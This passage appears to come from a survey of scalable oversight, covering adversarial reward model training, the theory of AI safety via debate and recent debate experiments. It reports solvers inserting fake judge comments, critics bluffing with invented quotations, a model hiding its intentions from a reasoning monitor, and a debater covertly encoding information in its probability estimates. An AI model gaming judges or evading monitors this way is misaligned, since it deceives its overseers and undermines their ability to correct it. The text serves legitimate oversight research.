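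*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* acknowledges that Adv-RM misses answers that fool every reward model it uses. In its gold-model experiments, the two reward models differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training data, so any bias in the data could affect both. Adv-RM left more sycophancy than Beigi and colleagues' own method, which they attribute to shared biases. If the people who labelled the data tended to reward agreement, both reward models would learn to do the same. The Auditor could also inherit such biases, since its genuine examples come from the same kind of data, and Beigi and colleagues list flaws in the preference data among the failures their method may miss.

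The tests of Adv-RM include a possible example of shared errors. People judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron successful, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, acting as judge, agreed in only 24% of cases. The same judge rated 99% of the attacks on Skywork and 82% of those on Nemotron successful, much closer to the human figures. The paper notes that adversarial answers may also fool language-model judges. This judge may have missed so many attacks on Llama-Nemotron because both models come from the Llama family, but a single comparison can't establish that.

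In their survey, Wang and colleagues extend their point about shared blind spots. They warn that without outside grounding, the evaluator and the policy can both collapse into relying on the same shortcuts, but the studies they cite support a weaker claim.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model both to write answers and to score them. A program supplies the reward for problems with known solutions. On human preference data, the model earns reward for ranking answers as people did, and on open-ended prompts it scores its own answers. Without the human preference data, the model's accuracy as a judge on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose only from 57.2% before training to 62.4%. With the preference data but without the problems with known solutions, it reached 84.7%, even though the model was still scoring its own open-ended answers. This is good evidence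 that the model needed human preferences to become a reliable judge. It doesn't show a good judge getting worse, because the model trained without those data was never a good judge.

The survey also cites *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) for the claim that evaluators and policies often converge on shared blind spots. But the paper's experiments used outside labels throughout. In every round, a gold model labelled fresh answers from the latest policy, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The blind spots mostly got smaller, and overoptimisation shrank from round to round, though most methods improved little after the third round and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping the labels from every earlier round worked much better than the alternatives, which fits the premise that a solver must keep old repairs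 while acquiring new ones. Policies that continued from an earlier, already overoptimised policy often failed to recover, so repairing the evaluator did not undo all the damage.

The survey cites a third study for that claim. Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The policy evaded the evaluator rather than converging with it. The collapse the survey warns of is plausible, and the arithmetic above shows how it could happen, but none of these studies observed it.

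### Training for longer or with another method

Even with a perfect source of labels, repeated repair should bring diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives this from a formula for the policy's true score. Let d measure how far training has moved the policy from the original model. With one reward model, the gold score is d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. If designers instead retrain the reward model k times, and each version guides the policy over a distance d/k, the scores add up to

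d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. Using four reward models instead of one adds about 1.39βd, while going from four to eight adds only another 0.69βd. Retraining has no effect on errors captured by α, including the regressional errors that come from selecting on a noisy score. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it should fail when the rounds become very short. The slowdown that Wolf and colleagues found after three rounds broadly matches the formula's prediction.

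The longest comparison for adversarial repair is in the Adv-RM study, at two to three times as many training steps. The researchers stopped repairing the reward model after two rounds because their attack no longer succeeded. As with image classifiers and Go programs, that doesn't show that a new attacker would fail. Tamber and colleagues point out that the researchers also didn't test the repaired reward models against standard attacks.

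Beigi and colleagues' comparison is closer to an independent test, because a different team applied Adv-RM to different tasks and trained the policies with a different algorithm, PPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the increase in sycophancy and 39% of the increase in code gaming, so its benefits carried over to the new conditions, but much of the exploitation remained. Beigi and colleagues were also comparing Adv-RM with their own method, which they may have tuned more carefully.

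The Auditor has had no comparable test. Beigi and colleagues did not train a second Hacker against the finished Auditor. They argue that it can safely stay frozen because it has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, and an ordinary policy should put less pressure on it. Their transfer tests suggest that it can detect some kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on, though unevenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on length detected the other fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

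## Debate as an argument about opponents and judges

Retraining a reward model fixes only the errors that someone has already found. Debate instead leaves the fallible judge unchanged and helps it with each decision by adding an opponent that gains from pointing out flaws in an answer. The 2018 proposal included a mathematical argument that this help could be very large, and much of the later theory examines that argument's assumptions.

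### The game

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind.

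Each agent needs to show only one flaw in the other's case, and an agent that changes its answer partway through, say to Hawaii, loses. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, which keeps it short. The judge never sees a full list of the reasons for and against each place.

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. The designers have no independent test of honesty, so if they rewarded both agents for it, the agents could settle on consistent lies. Neither agent has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer. The designers hope training makes each agent tell the truth as convincingly as it can.

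The hope that debate will reward honesty depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent facing a capable opponent does best to be honest from the start. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### A judge who checks one ending

The mathematical argument treats a debate as a game tree. Suppose Alice defends a claim by choosing one of two opening arguments, and Bob chooses one of two replies. Each combination ends in a simple fact that the judge can check, marked 1 if it favours Alice and 0 if it favours Bob.

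| Alice's opening | Bob replies X | Bob replies Y |
|---|---|---|
| Argument L | 1 | 0 |
| Argument R | 1 | 1 |

The claim is true if Alice has an opening that wins against every reply, as R does here. A judge working alone might have to check all four endings to learn this. With two capable debaters, Alice opens with R, Bob replies, and the judge checks one ending. If the bottom right entry were 0, the claim would be false because Bob could beat either opening with Y, and the judge would again need to check only one ending.

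A debate with 20 alternating moves can end in 1,048,576 ways, but the judge checks only one ending. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the final score, and the winner is probably the better player.

In complexity theory, a judge who answers alone can handle the class P, the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows polynomially with the length of the question. A judge who checks an answer supplied by one agent can handle NP. With an opponent, the judge can handle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the check H(q, x, y) succeeds?", where q is the question, x is Alice's move and y is Bob's. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE,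 the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice must say how many primes there are below 2^100, a range too large to search, and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Alice can avoid losing only by giving the right total at the start.

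Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge's check never fails.

### Four premises

Debate can defeat a false answer only if four conditions hold. Each has a counterpart when an adversary chooses tests for a program or a policy.

| In a debate | When an adversary chooses tests |
|---|---|
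| 1. The case for a false answer contains a flaw that someone could find | A bad solver fails some test that a search could reach |
| 2. The opponent finds the flaw | The adversary's search reaches that test |
| 3. The opponent can show it in a step the judge can check | The evaluator can score what the solver did on that test |
| 4. The judge decides that step correctly | The proxy score P equals the true score G on that test |

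Sorting networks met the first, third and fourth premises, because a known set of inputs catches every faulty network and a program can score each one exactly. The second premise failed for KataGo, because ordinary self-play didn't explore the positions that expose its weakness with ring-shaped groups.

Debaters, like solvers, need to keep earlier repairs. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to an agent that has gone back to lying. The two sides also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Training one model to play both roles meets this requirement.

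The third premise is doubtful for questions that depend on many considerations, none of them decisive. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary, which works if the considerations can be added together. Irving and colleagues are less sure it works when evidence combines in other ways. They also imagine a judge who must rule on one line of a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The judge might manage by checking the logic without understanding the terms, but they admit that this will leave readers uneasy.

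All four premises are about false answers. For true answers, debate also requires that the opponent can't win with an unfounded objection. The equivalent requirement for tests is that a good solver can pass them, which a designer can enforce separately, as Code-A1 did with its reference solution. In a debate, the only safeguard is the judge who hears the objection.

### Errors that both sides can use

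What the debaters say affects the judge's rates of false passes and false fails. The agent defending an answer benefits from making false passes more likely, and the critic benefits from making false fails more likely. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward was one minus the solver's, so the critic got the same reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution as for exposing a real mistake.

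The game tree shows how a judge's rare errors can decide a debate. Suppose that in the 20-move debate, with ten moves for each side, Alice's claim is true but she has only one winning plan, with a single right move at every turn. Bob's choices can lead that plan to 2^10, or 1,024, different endings, and Alice is sure to win only if the judge gets all of them right. If the judge wrongly rejects one good ending in 1,000, independently and at random, there is a 64% chance that the judge will get at least one of the 1,024 wrong. A perfect Bob will steer the debate there, so Alice will lose most such debates even though the judge is right about 99.9% of individual endings.

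That is close to the worst case. Many true claims have several good arguments for them, so Alice could choose one that avoids the judge's mistakes. A real Bob also doesn't know in advance where the judge errs, although he could well learn this from thousands of training debates before the same judge.

Irving and colleagues raised the same concern about people. Human judges tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and an honest debater may rely on a premise that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. They expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but left open whether people reach it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

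### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A perfect judge would not be enough either, because of what Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. A dishonest debater gives a long argument that must contain a mistake, but neither side can say where it is.

Let N be a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. Alice claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. She splits that range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. But to show the flaw in her argument, he has to name the half that contains the divisor, then the correct half of that half, and so on for about 1,024 rounds. Doing this reliably would mean factoring N, and nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers of this kind.

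If Bob guesses, his first wrong guess takes the debate into a range where Alice's claim is true. The debate ends at a number that doesn't divide N. The judge checks it correctly and gives Alice the win.

Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, but she doesn't need to. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as an imbalance of effort, in which the dishonest strategy takes little computation but the honest debater must solve an intractable problem to beat it. The PSPACE theorem avoids this because its debaters have unlimited computing power and could factor N.

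The judge could settle this debate by running the fast test. A long physical derivation or an economic forecast may have no such test, and then the judge needs a rule for flaws that Bob can't locate. If the judge ignores them, false answers with obfuscated arguments will pass. But if Bob can win by saying that some step must be wrong, he can say the same about every long argument, including the sound ones. In an argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, Alice can reasonably defend any single step, and Bob can reasonably doubt the whole argument, because the chance that every step is right is only 37%.

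### Fixing the procedure in advance

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, assumes the debaters' computing power is limited. The designers fix a procedure M for answering the question, in which some steps may call for human judgement. M is too long for the judge to carry out, but the debaters can run it. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, may stop her at any step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

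Bob no longer has to solve anything harder than the original question. He runs M himself and looks for the first place where Alice's record differs from his. If M is the fast test for prime numbers, Alice has to report the steps of that test and can't use the argument about halves of a range. Bob can then find her first false report. The paper proves that the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected reward, even with limited computing time.

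Human judgement complicates this, because people asked the same question don't always give the same answer. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit randomness by choosing outcomes that each look plausible but would almost never occur together, and they knew of no natural protocol that prevented it. The doubly-efficient protocol has one, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out step by step:

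1. Alice states the probability that the next bit in the record of M is a 1.
2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. If the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks the stated probability is wrong.
5. The judge then samples that step many times and rules against Alice if her figure is too far out.

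Neither debater can choose the outcome alone, because the sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is.

The guarantee has two main conditions. The designers need a procedure, M, that gives the right answer and that a debater has enough compute to run. In the version with random steps, M must also be "K-Lipschitz", meaning that a small shift in the probabilities of the human answers changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. Without this condition, Alice could add up many errors that are each too small for the judge to detect.

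The work needed for a check depends on K and not directly on the length of M, so in principle the judge can oversee very long procedures. But with K = 1 in the proof, the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in a stated probability, and the formula requires about 20 million samples of the disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually far from the best possible, but nobody could collect that many human judgements to settle one point.

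Holland and colleagues show that the margin for error also lets Alice adjust every probability slightly, stay within what the judge will accept, and still win with a correct answer. The pattern of adjustments can carry information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information per round grows with the square of the size of the adjustments, and it adds up over the rounds. So even a debate that reaches the right verdict may also have served another purpose. Holland and colleagues propose looking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which limits how much Alice can do this but makes more work for the judge.

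### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Many questions have no agreed procedure for finding the answer. We may only be able to check an argument once someone supplies it. In that case Alice chooses the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is meant for such questions. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then disputes one of his estimates, and the debate continues with that smaller claim.

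In the argument with 100 steps, Bob can answer 99% every time. He doesn't know which step is wrong, but Alice doesn't either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is mistaken. Not knowing where the flaw is now hurts the debater who chose the argument, rather than the critic as in the original game.

In return, the protocol requires true claims to have *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of their parts. Suppose all 100 steps are certain and the conclusion needs every one. Bob can still answer 99% each time, an error too small for Alice to win by disputing it, and the conclusion's probability drops to 37%. An argument with three independent lines of support, each 80% likely to be sufficient, is much more stable. If Bob lowers each by one percentage point, the probability that at least one line succeeds falls only from 99.2% to 99.1%.

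*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this protocol as its example and suggests that a lack of stable arguments might make the system less useful but not less safe, because agents would fail to establish some true answers without becoming better able to establish false ones. A greater concern in the sketch is that some false claims may have compelling step-by-step arguments. It says that protocols with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent, avoid this problem, but that prover-estimator debate does not.

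A more recent theoretical paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), describes the aim of debate as solving broad classes of problems with few appeals to human judgement. It models that judgement as a source that answers each question with a definite yes or no, so the fourth premise remains an assumption.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge must look at. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest total number of bits of the question and transcript that the judge must inspect for the honest side to be able to force the right verdict. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can write as much as they like, and that the judge follows a fixed rule and correctly reads each bit it inspects.

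Their basic method applies to any question that a circuit of simple logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate where he says she is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate and her values for its two inputs. For example, Alice loses if she recorded an output of 1 for an AND gate with inputs of 1 and 0. The judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, which is about 23 bits for a million gates.

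Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same method to the judge's work. If a debate ends with a long calculation by the judge, Alice can do the calculation instead and Bob can point to an error in it. So for any problem that debates of reasonable length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The judge can't do much better than this, because a rule that reads k bits can involve at most 2^k different positions in all, so an answer that depends on every bit of the question requires reading at least log₂(n) bits.

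This efficiency has a drawback when the judge makes mistakes, because the verdict depends on a single check that a debater chooses. Suppose each gate stands for a small human judgement, and the judge would wrongly reject a correct value at one gate in 10,000. A circuit of a million gates then has about 100 places where a dishonest Bob can overturn a true answer, and he needs only one. A dishonest Alice would look for gates where the judge accepts wrong values.

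### Judges who are wrong in the same way every time

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that a judge's random errors should average out over training, so it focuses on systematic errors, such as a bias that most people share. The sketch requires that human judgements have only limited systematic error relative to the truth, and that the model standing in for human judges have only limited systematic error relative to those humans. It also says that nobody yet knows how low these errors must be.

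A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a protocol that tolerates some of these errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may change the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such change.

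The rule deliberately lets the critic cause false fails to guard against false passes. An argument that depends on one human judgement will lose because Bob can rewrite that judgement, but one with several separate supports may survive. The designers also have to stop Bob from rewriting too much, and his set could be too large to list. The post suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to mark which questions to reject, and testing it on a random sample.

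The difficulty is deciding which set of questions the fraction should be measured on. Suppose people are wrong on one ordinary question in 1,000. Trained debaters might steer the judge towards a strange kind of question that makes up one in 10,000 of the ordinary ones, and people could be wrong about all of those without breaking the assumption. Measuring the error on the questions that debates produce would avoid this, but the designers would then have to trust human judgement on the questions that the debaters selected.

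Readers of the post also asked how anyone could set ε for questions with no known answers. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. The second method bases the safety margin on whether the system remains useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

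*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) considers changing the judges. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The argument assumes that jurors make different mistakes. If they share a bias, a majority vote preserves it, however large the jury.

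A jury of seven shows why. If each juror is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. On a misleading question, where each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 13% of the time, so voting makes the shared error worse. If the jurors differ, and a certain trick always fools two of them while the other five are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time.

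Debaters influence which questions such a jury faces, so its average performance on typical questions would not show how safe it is. Carro and colleagues, whose own jury experiments had mixed results, say that Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard the worst claim a debater could reach as the crucial case. A debater trained against the jury of seven would look for an argument that fools four members at once, so the protection depends on how rare such arguments are and how hard they are to find.

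## What debate experiments have found

Most debate experiments have used models that were not trained to debate. These experiments can show whether a critic's arguments help a judge, but not what the critic and the solver learn to do when the judge's verdict is their reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report that training debaters made the judge more accurate. Its debaters argued about a text that the judge could not see, so they could help the judge just by quoting it. Each debater also had to defend the answer it was assigned, even if that answer was wrong.

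Two studies from 2026 come closer to the original proposal. In both, the solver chooses its own answer to a mathematics problem that the judge can read in full, and a critic then attacks it.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the solver and the smaller Flash Lite, with its weights frozen, as the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

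One model learned to play both solver and critic, and its private reasoning in each role was hidden from the judge and the other player. After reading the solution and the critique, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, so a six-to-two vote in its favour gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reference answers were used only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

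| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading the critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the first row and the last. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison used three runs without a critic and four with one.

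The decline in accuracy without a critic matters more in practice than the height of the peak. The researchers could locate the peak because they had the correct answers. Designers who need a judge usually don't have those answers, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

To follow the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. In terms of the false-pass rate a and the false-fail rate b, it equals

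(1 − a − b) · √( g(1 − g) / [q(1 − q)] ),

where g is the share of solutions that are correct and q is the share that the judge passes. It is 1 for a perfect judge and positive exactly when a + b is below 1. Without a critic it fell steadily.

The transcripts help explain the fall. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts but didn't develop these tricks.

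The critic learned to point out steps that the solver really had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a number had to be real, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. In most runs the critic was told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and in another it was told to make the strongest case against the solver. Both versions ended up behaving the same way, since both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

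The size of the benefit is uncertain because the training setup also slowed the solver's learning. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning should itself delay the solver's discovery of the judge's weaknesses, so the critic's arguments may not explain all of the delay. A run with no critic at the lower learning rate would separate the two effects.

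The team also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffing. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and put its claims in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge was still more reliable than with no critic, and accuracy was higher. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy further, almost to the level the normal judge had reached without a reply. The replies also contained many capitals and accusations, so the extra turn improved the verdicts without making the arguments more honest. With the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage.

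These experiments mostly support the view that adversaries build robustness, but only within limits that the designers set. One of these limits restricted the critic to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that without some restriction of this kind, debate training would probably lead to judge hacking by default. However, a critic with only 150 words may not be able to explain a subtle mistake.

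### A critic that learned to object to everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic did learn to mislead the judge. An open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both solver and critic, and a Llama model with 8 billion was the judge. The problems were the harder ones from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. The solver's accuracy rose, and it ended up more accurate than a solver trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language.

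In a longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice. It learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and attack it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply. The critic's attacks took longer to mislead a stronger judge, the same Qwen model, but that judge still rejected more correct solutions over time. These results come from one run of each design.

The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on differences between scores. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critic's attacks cut the judge's approval rate to 20% for correct solutions and 5% for wrong ones. The judge then rejects most correct solutions (b = 0.8), but a + b = 0.85, which is still below 1. Correct solutions therefore score higher on average, and training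 continues to favour them, though with a weaker signal. An exploitative critic need not ruin the solver, as long as its objections work better against wrong answers than right ones.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions correctly, which they think is why Wells and colleagues had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues also mention that their own models were more capable and that they trained all of the model's parameters.

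Difficulty is a plausible explanation, because a critic that faces mostly correct solutions can earn reward mainly from false fails. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and still saw the critic exploit the judge when they didn't limit the length of critiques, and bluff when they weakened the judge. Wells and colleagues' critic could write up to 768 tokens in a turn, several times the 150-word limit. Critique length and the judge's ability to check critiques therefore seem at least as important as task difficulty. Speaking order doesn't distinguish the studies, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

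### Weak judges and wide gaps

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the solver. Their test with the weakened judge fits that description, but weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap between it and the solver. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two effects in an experiment without a critic. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, using frozen judges of various sizes and families, in 12 pairings.

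In one pairing, the judge is further ahead of the solver than in another, both in size and in measured skill. If that gap determined how long a judge lasts before it fails, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second.

| | 0.5-billion solver, 3-billion judge | 1.5-billion solver, 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's size relative to the solver | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 27% | 22% |
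| Wrong answers accepted late in training | 86% | 54% |
| Steps until the judge was half fooled | 26 | 90 |

A judge was "half fooled" once it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The first judge reached that point 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison between two pairings, also chosen in advance, gave a result in the same direction. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone was a poor predictor, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended up anywhere from 37% to 85% fooled.

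Wang says that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the solver, so the study hardly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which a judge supervises a more capable model. It does show that being more capable than the solver doesn't protect a judge.

The hacks Wang found were simple. One solution correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A critic could have caught this by adding the three numbers, so the first reading should hold most easily for mistakes of this kind.

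Skill at persuading a judge may also generalize to new problems better than skill at solving them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, a solver rewarded according to the true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. A solver rewarded by the judge showed a smaller drop in reward. They suggest that a judge's mistakes are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a solver could learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, and the trick would work on the rest.

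### Critics that nobody trained

A critic can also help a judge score answers without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the solver argues for its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A stronger model acted as solver and critic, and a weaker one acted as judge.

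They scored the judges by macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" labels that are right with the share of correct answers the judge recognises. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column in the table gives the share of accurate verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

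| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

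The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the judges' false-pass rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the false-fail rate hardly changed.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must offer a "usable advantage", meaning that it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and that the judge checks what it says. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. Both conditions failed together, so the five pairings can't show which matters more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add a mathematics task and describe the condition instead as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

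These results support the first reading for a critic that was free to agree with the solver and was not trained with rewards for rejections. That critic had little reason to cause false fails, and it was closer to an independent reviewer than to an opponent. Nearly all of the benefit came from its first statement. In the successful pairings, further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

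Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* looks at what happens when critics do try to win. The researchers imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting among them. For each of 28 questions on programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model estimated the probability that the solution was right. These scores let the researchers work out which solution would win if the solver picked the best of several solutions and the critic picked the most damaging of several critiques.

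On the programming questions, solutions selected by the judge's score alone were more likely to win and less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critic's most damaging arguments over its ordinary ones made almost no difference to accuracy, though the results were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

The effect varied by question. It was positive on five of the programming questions, where a determined critic could find an input that the program handled incorrectly. One program was supposed to compute the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique contained no clear counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used the example of a star with two arms of length one, for which the program gives 6. The critic said the right answer was 4, and the judge's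 estimate fell to zero.

The program is indeed wrong, but the critic also made an error. From the middle of a three-point line, the walk takes one step to reach either end, then four more on average to reach the other end, for a total of 5. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a false claim, and the same critic could presumably have made a similar error about a correct program. On another question, where no critique contained a successfully computed counterexample, choosing the most damaging critiques reduced accuracy.

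A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal. Picking the critique that produced the lowest score added little, except on programming questions when the solver could also reply. This pattern would be expected if much of the variation between critiques is noise.

Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic is good enough seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which critics that didn't train alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The amount of pressure on the solver may explain the difference. If an untrained solver uses a certain trick once in 1,000 attempts, the trick has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 solutions. During reinforcement learning, the solver can find such a trick and come to use it regularly, as happened with the impersonated judges.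 A fixed critic may therefore be enough for choosing among a model's existing answers, but not for training a model that can learn to get around it.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested human judges, whom debate was meant to help, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The study covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Participants chose between two statements about one development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the development in general.

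With debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them unsure would have raised accuracy by nearly nine points. The final accuracy matches 53 correct answers out of 92, which is too few to show that the judges ended up better than chance.

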